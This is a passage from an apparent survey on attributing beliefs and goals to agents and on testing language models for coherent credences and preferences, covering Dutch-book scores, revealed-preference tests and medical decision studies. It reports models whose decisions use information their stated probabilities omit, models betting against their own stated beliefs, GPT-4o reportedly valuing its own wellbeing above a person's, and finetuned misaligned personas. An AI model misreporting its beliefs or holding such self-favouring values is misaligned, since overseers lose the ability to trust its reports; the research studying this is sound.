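Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The policy is easy to compute from a compatible pair, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the middle of the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The program for the player who wants to lose is only two minus signs longer than the program for the player who wants to win.

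They also conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which moves are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is a single character long.

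The conjecture matters less than it might seem. The shortest description of a chess engine may be that it searches five moves ahead for a win, but the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer, so simplicity gives the observer little reason to reject them.

Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's requirement that attributed beliefs and desires be reasonable is another such assumption.

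### Real patterns

Simplicity may still help to decide whether an attribution is worth making at all. Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

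His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by one rule, according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer in this grid and have it play chess. To predict its moves from the rule, an observer would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats it as a chess player only has to look for a good move, but will occasionally be wrong.

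The trivial attribution fails this test. "Print 0, then 1, and repeat" describes the box completely, so adding a belief about doom only makes the description longer. For a device with no pattern in its behaviour, the attribution would have to contain the entire list of outputs. This argument is a good reply to the claim that every system is an agent in any interesting sense, and McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that the trivial attribution is ever a fruitful explanation.

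Requiring an attribution to shorten the description doesn't determine which attribution is right when several do so, and Dennett accepts this. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her well and both are sometimes wrong, but on different occasions, and they may disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He does reject interpretations that need one excuse after another, such as that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates in foil, and so on. But the chess player who wants to lose and reverses her goals passes this test, since a single odd assumption accounts for every move.

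Millhouse (2021) proposes the stricter criterion that a short program must be able to compute the interpretation from the physical system. This would rule out interpreting a falling stone as a chess player by using an enormous table that translates its positions into moves.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates how probable it is that an object is an agent rather than a device, given the path it takes. The object moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The "device" hypothesis is that it follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. The "agent" hypothesis is that it wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best available step, apart from occasional errors. The device hypothesis averages over many possible tables, and the agent hypothesis averages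 over the four goals and many error rates. The observer gives the two hypotheses equal credence at first and applies Bayes' rule to the path.

The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each hypothesis gives to the path, so lower is better:

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 100 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
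| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

These verdicts seem sensible, but they depend on the list of goals. If "keep going round in circles" were on the list, the agent hypothesis would do much better on the first path. Verdicts can also depend on whether the agent is allowed to change its goal. On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device hypothesis scored 64.49, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.14, and an agent that could change its goal scored 30.30, so allowing the goal to change reversed the verdict from device to agent.

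Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They describe the result as a subjective probability and warn that under one measure of complexity, which counts computing time, "everything may look like an agent". They remedy this by giving agent hypotheses a lower prior. They also assume in their experiments that the object knows the layout of the grid, so the experiments compare goals and don't test whether the object has any particular belief.

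### Limits on what an observer may attribute

Another reply restricts the goals and beliefs directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its behaviour well. On this measure, a system is never goal-directed towards something it can't affect. This excludes the doom environment, because nothing the box prints there makes any difference, but it doesn't exclude the recipe that specifies the box, because there every digit makes a difference.

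Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or just not being hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese and each responds to what it expects the other to do, the calculation becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Identifying the mouse's goal seems less of a problem than they suggest, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or for bread, and see what the mouse does. But someone still has to decide which goals are worth testing.

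A natural limit on attributing beliefs is Dennett's older rule that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. The box ignores its inputs, so under this rule it has no beliefs about doom or the lamp. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular and that a definition of agency should start from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Some experiments on language models, described in a later section, rely only on behaviour but fix the possible beliefs and goals in advance.

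Even with strict limits on interpretation, an observer may be able to infer little about a system's beliefs. Suppose the observer of the three cups assumes that the searcher is rational and wants the prize, and then sees it lift the first cup and the second. The observer can conclude that the searcher considers the third cup no more likely to hold the prize than either of the others. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit that behaviour, but so do 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Only further choices, such as bets on the cups, could distinguish them.

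## Testing language models against rationality axioms

An observer who is free to assign any beliefs and goals can describe every device as an agent. Experimenters who test language models avoid this by deciding in advance what the beliefs and goals are about, such as a list of events or sums of money. Some sets of answers then fit no combination of beliefs and goals. Experimenters also have only a limited number of answers, whereas Savage's theorem assumes a ranking of every possible act.

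In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using representation theorems designed for finite data. Each theorem gives a condition that a set of answers meets if and only if some probability function, some utility function or both can account for the answers. If a model's answers meet the condition, no further analysis of the same answers can show them to be irrational by that standard. The experimenter doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

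### Probabilities for related events

The test for probabilities is Andrews's Dutch-book score, the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked. The profit has to be measured per dollar because, as Filbry and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can increase the profit from any Dutch book by multiplying the stakes.

The score is most useful when the events are related in several ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.5 to rain in New York, 0.3 to rain in both and 0.5 to rain in at least one. Any three of these are coherent, but all four together are not. A bookmaker can buy $1 bets on "both" and "at least one" from the model for $0.80 in total and sell it $1 bets on each city for $1.00 in total. Whatever the weather, the bets bought pay as much as the bets sold, so the bookmaker gains $0.20 on total stakes of $4, a score of 0.05. The score also equals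 the smallest correction needed, because changing each probability by 0.05 can make all four coherent and no set of smaller changes can.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this score to models' forecasts about stock returns. It found substantial incoherence, which was worse when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

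Earlier work used separate checks for particular rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten such checks and counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks comparing an event with its negation and 56% of those comparing two wordings of the same question.

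On some checks, less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On the market questions, violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error across the models tested. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

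### Choices from budgets

Suppose a model orders coffee and tea for an office, with $5 to spend each week. In the first week, coffee costs $1 a box and tea $2, and the model buys one box of coffee and two of tea. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys two boxes of coffee and one of tea. Each order costs the full $5, although the other week's order would have cost only $4. If more is always better, the first choice implies that the model prefers one box of coffee and two of tea to two of coffee and one of tea, and the second implies the opposite.

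Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if a chain of choices implies that order x is at least as good as order y, then x must not have been cheaper than y when the model bought y. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in a 1967 paper that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with quantity makes each purchase the best one affordable.

A computer can check this by looking for a utility u for each order and a positive value of money λ for each week. Swapping a week's order for another must not raise utility by more than the extra cost at that week's prices, multiplied by that week's λ. In the office example, the second order is $1 cheaper than the first at the first week's prices, so u₂ must be at most u₁ − λ₁. By the same reasoning, u₁ must be at most u₂ − λ₂, and no positive values of λ satisfy both conditions.

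Afriat also proposed an efficiency index for the size of a violation. A rejected order counts only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Here the rejected orders cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. Choices that satisfy GARP have an index of 1. Choices that violate GARP can also have an index of 1 if a rejected order cost exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids such ties with probability 1.

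An alternative measure is how much money a dealer could extract from the model. A dealer who buys each order in the week it costs $4 and sells it to the model in the week the model pays $5 gains $2 in total. This measure is positive whenever GARP fails, but a tiny change in the model's choices can make it jump, which is a drawback for Andrews, who also wants to use the scores as penalties in training.

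In the best-known study of this kind, from 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

### Choices under uncertainty

A model might have coherent credences and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them when it acts. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition that tests both together. The model spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. Suppose it makes these choices:

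| Round | Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 | $2 | $1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | $5 | $1 | $1 | 2 | 3 |

These choices satisfy GARP, since the portfolio from round 1 would have cost $7 in round 2, when the model had only $5. But no single credence in rain explains them if each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the one before. In round 2, rain and dry claims cost the same and the model bought more dry ones, so its credence in dry weather must be at least as high as its credence in rain. In round 1, rain claims cost twice as much as dry ones and the model still chose to have more money if it rained, so its credence in rain must be at least twice its credence in dry weather.

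To apply the condition in general, an observer lists pairs of payoffs with the larger one first, such as 6 and 1 from round 1 and 3 and 2 from round 2. Each state and each round must appear equally often among the larger payoffs and among the smaller ones. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the other. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1 for any such list. Here the product is 2 × 1 = 2, which violates the condition. Balancing the list cancels out the credences and the budgets, so only the declining value of extra money is left to explain the prices, and that can't explain buying more where claims cost more.

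Echenique and Saito proved that choices meet this condition if and only if they all fit a single probability function, which gives every state a positive probability, and a single utility function with this diminishing value of money. But these probabilities may differ from the model's own. The ice-cream stall's program, which valued money more on wet days, could pass the test and appear to have a credence in rain of 0.5 even if its actual credence were 0.2.

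As of August 2026, Andrews knew of nobody who had run this test on a language model, though *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies tests of this kind to people's portfolio choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) statistically estimates how strongly a language model's choices respond to differences in expected utility. The method cleanly separates this sensitivity from the model's beliefs and utilities, but choices under uncertainty give only weak evidence for telling the beliefs and utilities apart. The paper also warns that rival theories of choice can describe the same data.

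### Lotteries and stated preferences

Most of the evidence on preferences comes from simpler questions. Tak and colleagues, who found that models comply better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reason first, used a different test for each axiom:

- Completeness: ask the same question twice with the options in opposite order.
- Transitivity: compare every pair in a set of three options.
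- Continuity: offer $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raise the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch only once.
- Independence: mix the same third lottery into both options and check that the preference stays the same.

The example prompts for continuity and independence instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that passes therefore shows that it can follow a stated goal consistently, but this is weaker evidence that it has preferences of its own. Even without such an instruction, a model's choice may reflect its guess about what the experimenter wants. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned at length about whether an AI could receive money and which answer the user expected before choosing $30.

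Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to each model's choices, assuming that it prefers x to y with probability Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

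Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models grew. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

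Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the function should also predict choices between new options. They took 100 of these outcomes and wrote six variations of each, making a ladder of seven steps from least to most desirable. A model then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If it prefers an outcome to some statement, it should prefer an improved version of the outcome at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's preference for the ladder never weakened from one step to the next, and how often there was a statistically significant trend across the steps:

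| Model | Never weakened (%) | Significant trend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1 | 87.4 |

The average in the first column was 59.5% across all 16 model configurations. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time. So they almost always preferred the improved outcome to the original, but they sometimes chose a rival statement over the improved version but not over the original. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, while model size made no consistent difference.

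This is good evidence against a perfectly ordered set of values, but the first column is hard to interpret as a ranking of models. A model fails if it has one small dip in seven steps, but passes if it rejects every step of a ladder every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the first column, seemingly in part because its preferences hardly changed from step to step, which would also explain why it had the fewest significant trends.

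### Contradictions between repeated answers

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not necessarily incoherence, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may be indifferent. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked a model each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, placing two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both.

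Each question's score is the entropy of its groups of agreeing answers, which can be converted into an effective number of positions. Twenty answers that all agree count as 1 position, and an even split between two groups counts as 2. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced only one position.

Models finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse. One, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. Over 20 attempts to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Another, trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Researchers use such models to study misaligned goals, but Graham and colleagues object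 that attributing a goal or persona to a model assumes that the model holds it stably. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored coherence in two models finetuned on politically slanted economics.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the other models' low scores don't prove those models are coherent. Many of the questions have answers that developers train models to give, and a model that always refuses to answer counts as perfectly consistent. The two most incoherent finetuned models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may come from damaged abilities, though other finetuned models contradicted themselves without any such loss.

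Graham and colleagues also dispute a finding by Hägele and colleagues (2026) that larger models can become less coherent. Hägele's measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between answers. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The measure therefore tends to rise as models become more accurate. On the same data, four measures of how much the answers vary were all lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

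### Whether the norms apply

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of rationality don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it predicts text badly. Because the training text contains contradictions, a good model of it may need to contradict itself. If developers then train the model to be truthful, truth becomes a standard for its internal states, and the norms of coherence apply.

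They also define a model's credence in p as the total probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes when an observer asks whether p is the case, divided by the total for yes and no together. If the model gives 0.6 to "yes" answers, 0.2 to "no" answers and 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so a model can have credences and still be incoherent. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies.

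Hofweber and colleagues think a contradiction is hard to interpret even in a truthful model, because the model may be incoherent or may be accurately reproducing incoherent text. They suggest distinguishing these cases by training models on text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

Whether a model ought to be coherent matters for criticising it, but matters less for attributing beliefs to it, where the axioms serve as conditions for interpretation. If a pretrained model's probabilities allow no Dutch book, an observer can describe them with a single probability function whether or not the model ought to be coherent. This doesn't settle whether the function represents beliefs. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, that depends on how developers trained the model, which an observer can't tell from its answers alone.

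### One agent or several

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 when it plays a farmer and 0.3 when it plays a tour guide. A bookmaker can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains from the guide for $0.30 and sell it to the farmer for $0.60, for a certain profit of $0.30. But a bookmaker could do the same with any two people who disagree, even if each is coherent, so a Dutch book shows incoherence only if one agent makes all the bets.

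Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. He still counts different answers to a reworded problem as a violation. This is a sensible compromise, but someone has to decide when a change of wording becomes a change of role. Roles can also affect consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which models violated GARP considerably more when told to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts.

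*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the economic theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas experimenters must treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the choice. According to the survey, the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. If a model's answers in one role helped to predict its answers in another, an observer could treat the two roles as one agent. Otherwise the evidence supports attributing credences only to the model in a particular role.

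### Tests that are easy to pass

In the office example, a program that divided its $5 between coffee and tea at random each week would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. It would violate GARP only if it spent more than two thirds of the budget on the more expensive drink in both weeks, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If one week's budget could buy everything the other week's could and more, a program that spent all its money could never violate GARP. GPT-3.5's high scores came from choices between only two goods with a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews accepts that this was enough for the original experiment, but recommends more goods and more budgets, since a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

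More questions make random answers easier to detect, but a program following a simple rule can still pass. A program that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP for any number of budgets. If the goods are claims that pay out if it rains and claims that pay out if it stays dry, the program also meets Echenique and Saito's condition. An observer would then attribute to it a credence of 0.5 in rain, even though it uses no information about the weather.

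Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks. By their definitions, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional probability check, the one most closely related to accuracy, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Tak and colleagues found a comparable case in their ambiguity test. Most models strongly preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B seemed neutral, as expected utility theory would require, but it was mostly choosing by the order in which the options appeared.

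An experimenter can guard against this by checking that the answers change when the evidence does. If the program's share of rain claims stays at one half when the forecast changes from 10% to 90%, the attributed credence of 0.5 doesn't represent anything the program has learned about the weather.

### Coherent choices and bad goals

Andrews stresses that choices can satisfy every axiom and still serve terrible goals, just as coherent credences can be terrible forecasts. A model that consistently preferred more deaths to fewer would have no cycles in its preferences, so training it with Andrews's penalties alone would not penalize that preference. He therefore proposes the penalties as an addition to other methods of training and evaluation.

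Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny these preferences if asked about them directly.

But a forced choice can make indifference look like a goal. Graham and colleagues point out that a model with no preference between two nationalities still has to pick one, and may do it because of a weak association with a country's name. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option in 2025, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A utility function fitted to forced choices may predict other forced choices well, but it would poorly predict what the model does when it can decline to choose.

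## Whether a model's stated probabilities explain its medical decisions

A model's forecasts and choices can each be coherent even if the forecasts have nothing to do with the choices. Suppose a language model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of heart disease and, in a separate conversation, diagnoses the same patient with heart disease. The model may be acting on the 0.3 and treating a missed case as much worse than a false alarm, or the 0.3 may have no connection to the diagnosis. Developers need to know which, because different faults need different remedies. For example, a medical model that fails to ask patients follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or reluctant to bother them.

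Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use data to test whether a nearly rational agent could hold the stated probability as its real credence and still act as the model does. Economists who study people's beliefs often pay them for accurate reports, assuming that people want more money. Yamin and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to justify for a language model, so they do not assume a particular utility function for it.

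### Nearly rational agents

An agent that maximises expected utility always takes the best option, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a looser standard, the perturbed utility maximizer. This agent gives each action a a probability qₐ, and picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ qₐUₐ − C(q),

where Uₐ is the action's expected utility by the agent's own credences and C is a penalty, the regularizer. C is strictly convex, which means that a blend of two different sets of choice probabilities always has a lower penalty than the average of their two penalties.

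Suppose a correct diagnosis has a utility of 1, a wrong one 0, and deferring the decision 0.6. If the agent's credence in heart disease is 0.3, diagnosing the disease has an expected utility of 0.3, ruling it out 0.7 and deferring 0.6. A strict maximizer would always rule it out. With one standard regularizer, the negative entropy of the agent's distribution over actions, q, the agent rules it out 39% of the time, defers 35% of the time and diagnoses it 26% of the time. Other regularizers describe agents that depart from a default policy only when the gain is large enough, or agents for which attention takes effort.

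The utility function may depend on the action and on whether the patient has the disease, but not on the evidence about the patient. If it could depend on the evidence, any behaviour would fit any belief, just as every device counts as an agent when utility functions can be defined over whole histories.

This restriction can cause a model's values to be mistaken for unreported beliefs. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily because it considers untreated disease worse for them, and that its credences underestimate how much age raises the risk. Its diagnoses will then track the disease better than its stated probabilities do, even if it reports its credences faithfully. Yamin and colleagues would count the difference as belief that the model left out of its report, on the grounds that no observer could distinguish this model from one that had withheld a belief.

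### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Under the sufficiency condition, if a stated probability is the agent's real credence, the agent's choices should provide no further information about the truth. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 have the disease, the rate is 30% in both groups, so the diagnosis adds no information beyond the stated probability. If instead 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 have it, the rates are 60% and 10%, so the model's decisions use information not included in its stated probability.

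The condition doesn't require accuracy. The model would pass even if half of these patients had the disease, as long as the rate was the same in both groups. Sufficiency also holds for some agents that don't maximise expected utility, such as those that give too much weight to small probabilities.

By the monotonicity condition, a higher stated probability should shift the model's choices towards actions that are relatively better if the disease is present. For each action, let d be its utility if the disease is present minus its utility if the disease is absent. With the utilities above, d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0 for deferring and −1 for ruling it out. The average d of the model's choices must not fall as the stated probability rises:

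| Stated probability | Diagnoses disease | Defers | Rules it out | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |

This model passes because the average rises throughout, even though deferral becomes more common and then less common. An experimenter who doesn't know the utilities checks whether any values of d make the average rise throughout. Sometimes none do. For example, a model that can't defer will fail whatever its utilities are if it diagnoses the disease in 10%, 60% and 30% of cases at these three probabilities.

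Yamin and colleagues prove that the data meet both conditions if and only if a perturbed utility maximizer whose credences are the stated probabilities could have produced them. To construct this agent, however, they have to allow a regularizer that is convex but not strictly convex, so that a blend of two mixtures of actions may have a penalty equal to the average of theirs. Such an agent may have several equally good ways of mixing its actions, and it can use any of them.

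The two conditions are easy to meet. A model that defers on every patient meets both regardless of the probabilities it states, because its choices never vary and so carry no information. Yamin and colleagues use an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random to show that sufficiency alone isn't enough. But that agent also meets the weak form of the monotonicity condition, because its choices don't shift with its reports. Since the utilities are unrestricted, even a model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose could pass, as an agent whose utilities favor wrong diagnoses. A definite rise in the average is therefore much better evidence than the absence of a fall.

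### Four diagnoses and four models

The experiment covered four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient data, and the others used probabilistic models built by an expert in paediatrics. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per diagnosis, with five repetitions.

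Each case was a short description, such as a man aged 50 to 69 in hospital with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one conversation, the model gave the probability of the disease. In another, it answered whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as deferring. Using separate conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the decision, a known problem in experiments on people.

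Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairings of a model with a diagnosis. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted whether each patient had the disease, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by these percentages:

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
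| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That conclusion is fair for three of the diagnoses but less so for heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount.

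A model can fail the sufficiency test because of random error in its reports, even if it isn't withholding anything. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 0.1. If a model has a steady credence but reports it with random errors, its decisions will contain slightly more information about the patient than any single report does. Averaging several reports before running the test would help distinguish random error from withheld information. Recalibrating the probabilities against actual outcomes did not remove the failures, which is unsurprising because recalibration mostly relabels the same reports.

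Monotonicity held strictly in nine pairings and weakly in six, and failed only for Llama on fever. No model was strictly monotone on diabetes. The largest margin was Llama's on colic, although its decisions there also revealed a lot that its stated probabilities left out. A model's stated probabilities can therefore guide its decisions and still omit much of what those decisions depend on.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities were coherent. By the martingale property, the probability a model gives without knowing a patient's age should be the weighted average of those it gives for each age group. The models mostly violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those whose decisions agreed best with their stated probabilities weren't reliably the most coherent. This is possible because an agent can act consistently on incoherent credences.

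### What the decisions imply about costs

If an observer accepts the stated probabilities as credences, the decisions reveal how the model weighs its errors. For example, a model that never defers and diagnoses the disease whenever its credence exceeds 0.2 acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated such costs for the same models and diagnoses. They also asked the models to state the costs themselves. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched what a rational agent with each set of costs would have done:

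| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 | 75 | 100 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 73 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 61 | 85 |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they describe, but only a few numbers had to account for all the decisions on each diagnosis. The models described their own costs poorly. The results held when the researchers added random errors to the stated probabilities or averaged five reports.

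The last column suggests that a model follows its stated probability closely when the prompt includes it, and less closely otherwise. Putting a probability in the prompt also changed the costs, making the models less willing to defer. Changing only the credences did not predict how much decisions improved when the researchers supplied the correct probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 when they used costs re-estimated from the new decisions. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is more useful if either can change without the other, and here they changed together.

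### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave models an explicit goal. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each model first gave its probability, then received a market price and bet some of its $100. If its probability is 0.35 and the price is 0.25, it should bet on "yes", and the best bet for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its money is about $13.30.

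Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. On the real questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT-4o models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. The directions of the bets correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90 between two versions of the task with different utility functions, so the bets weren't random.

The price is itself evidence, and the models saw it only after giving their probabilities. A forecaster that moves its probability part of the way towards the price will still bet on the same side, but with less money. Such an update can explain small bets but not bets on the opposite side. Yamin and colleagues avoided this complication by giving the same evidence in both conversations.

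In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it gave way. A consistent model should give way less often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean greater consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it generally gave way more often when it was more confident.

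Good calibration didn't guarantee consistency. Stated confidence and confidence measured by sampling many answers had similar calibration errors (0.13 and 0.12, respectively), but their average consistency scores were 0.36 and 0.61. Pal and colleagues think two explanations are plausible. The methods may fail to measure the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief. The difference between methods supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result within single decisions. As models reasoned about moves in a grid world, changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action the model preferred.

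Specifying the goal also reveals a fault that the two conditions miss. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining to answer scores zero. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave useful confidence estimates but mostly kept answering when penalties made it better to abstain. If the utility function is left unspecified, a model that always answers still passes both conditions, because its choices fit a utility function that ignores the penalty.

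### Deliberate misreporting

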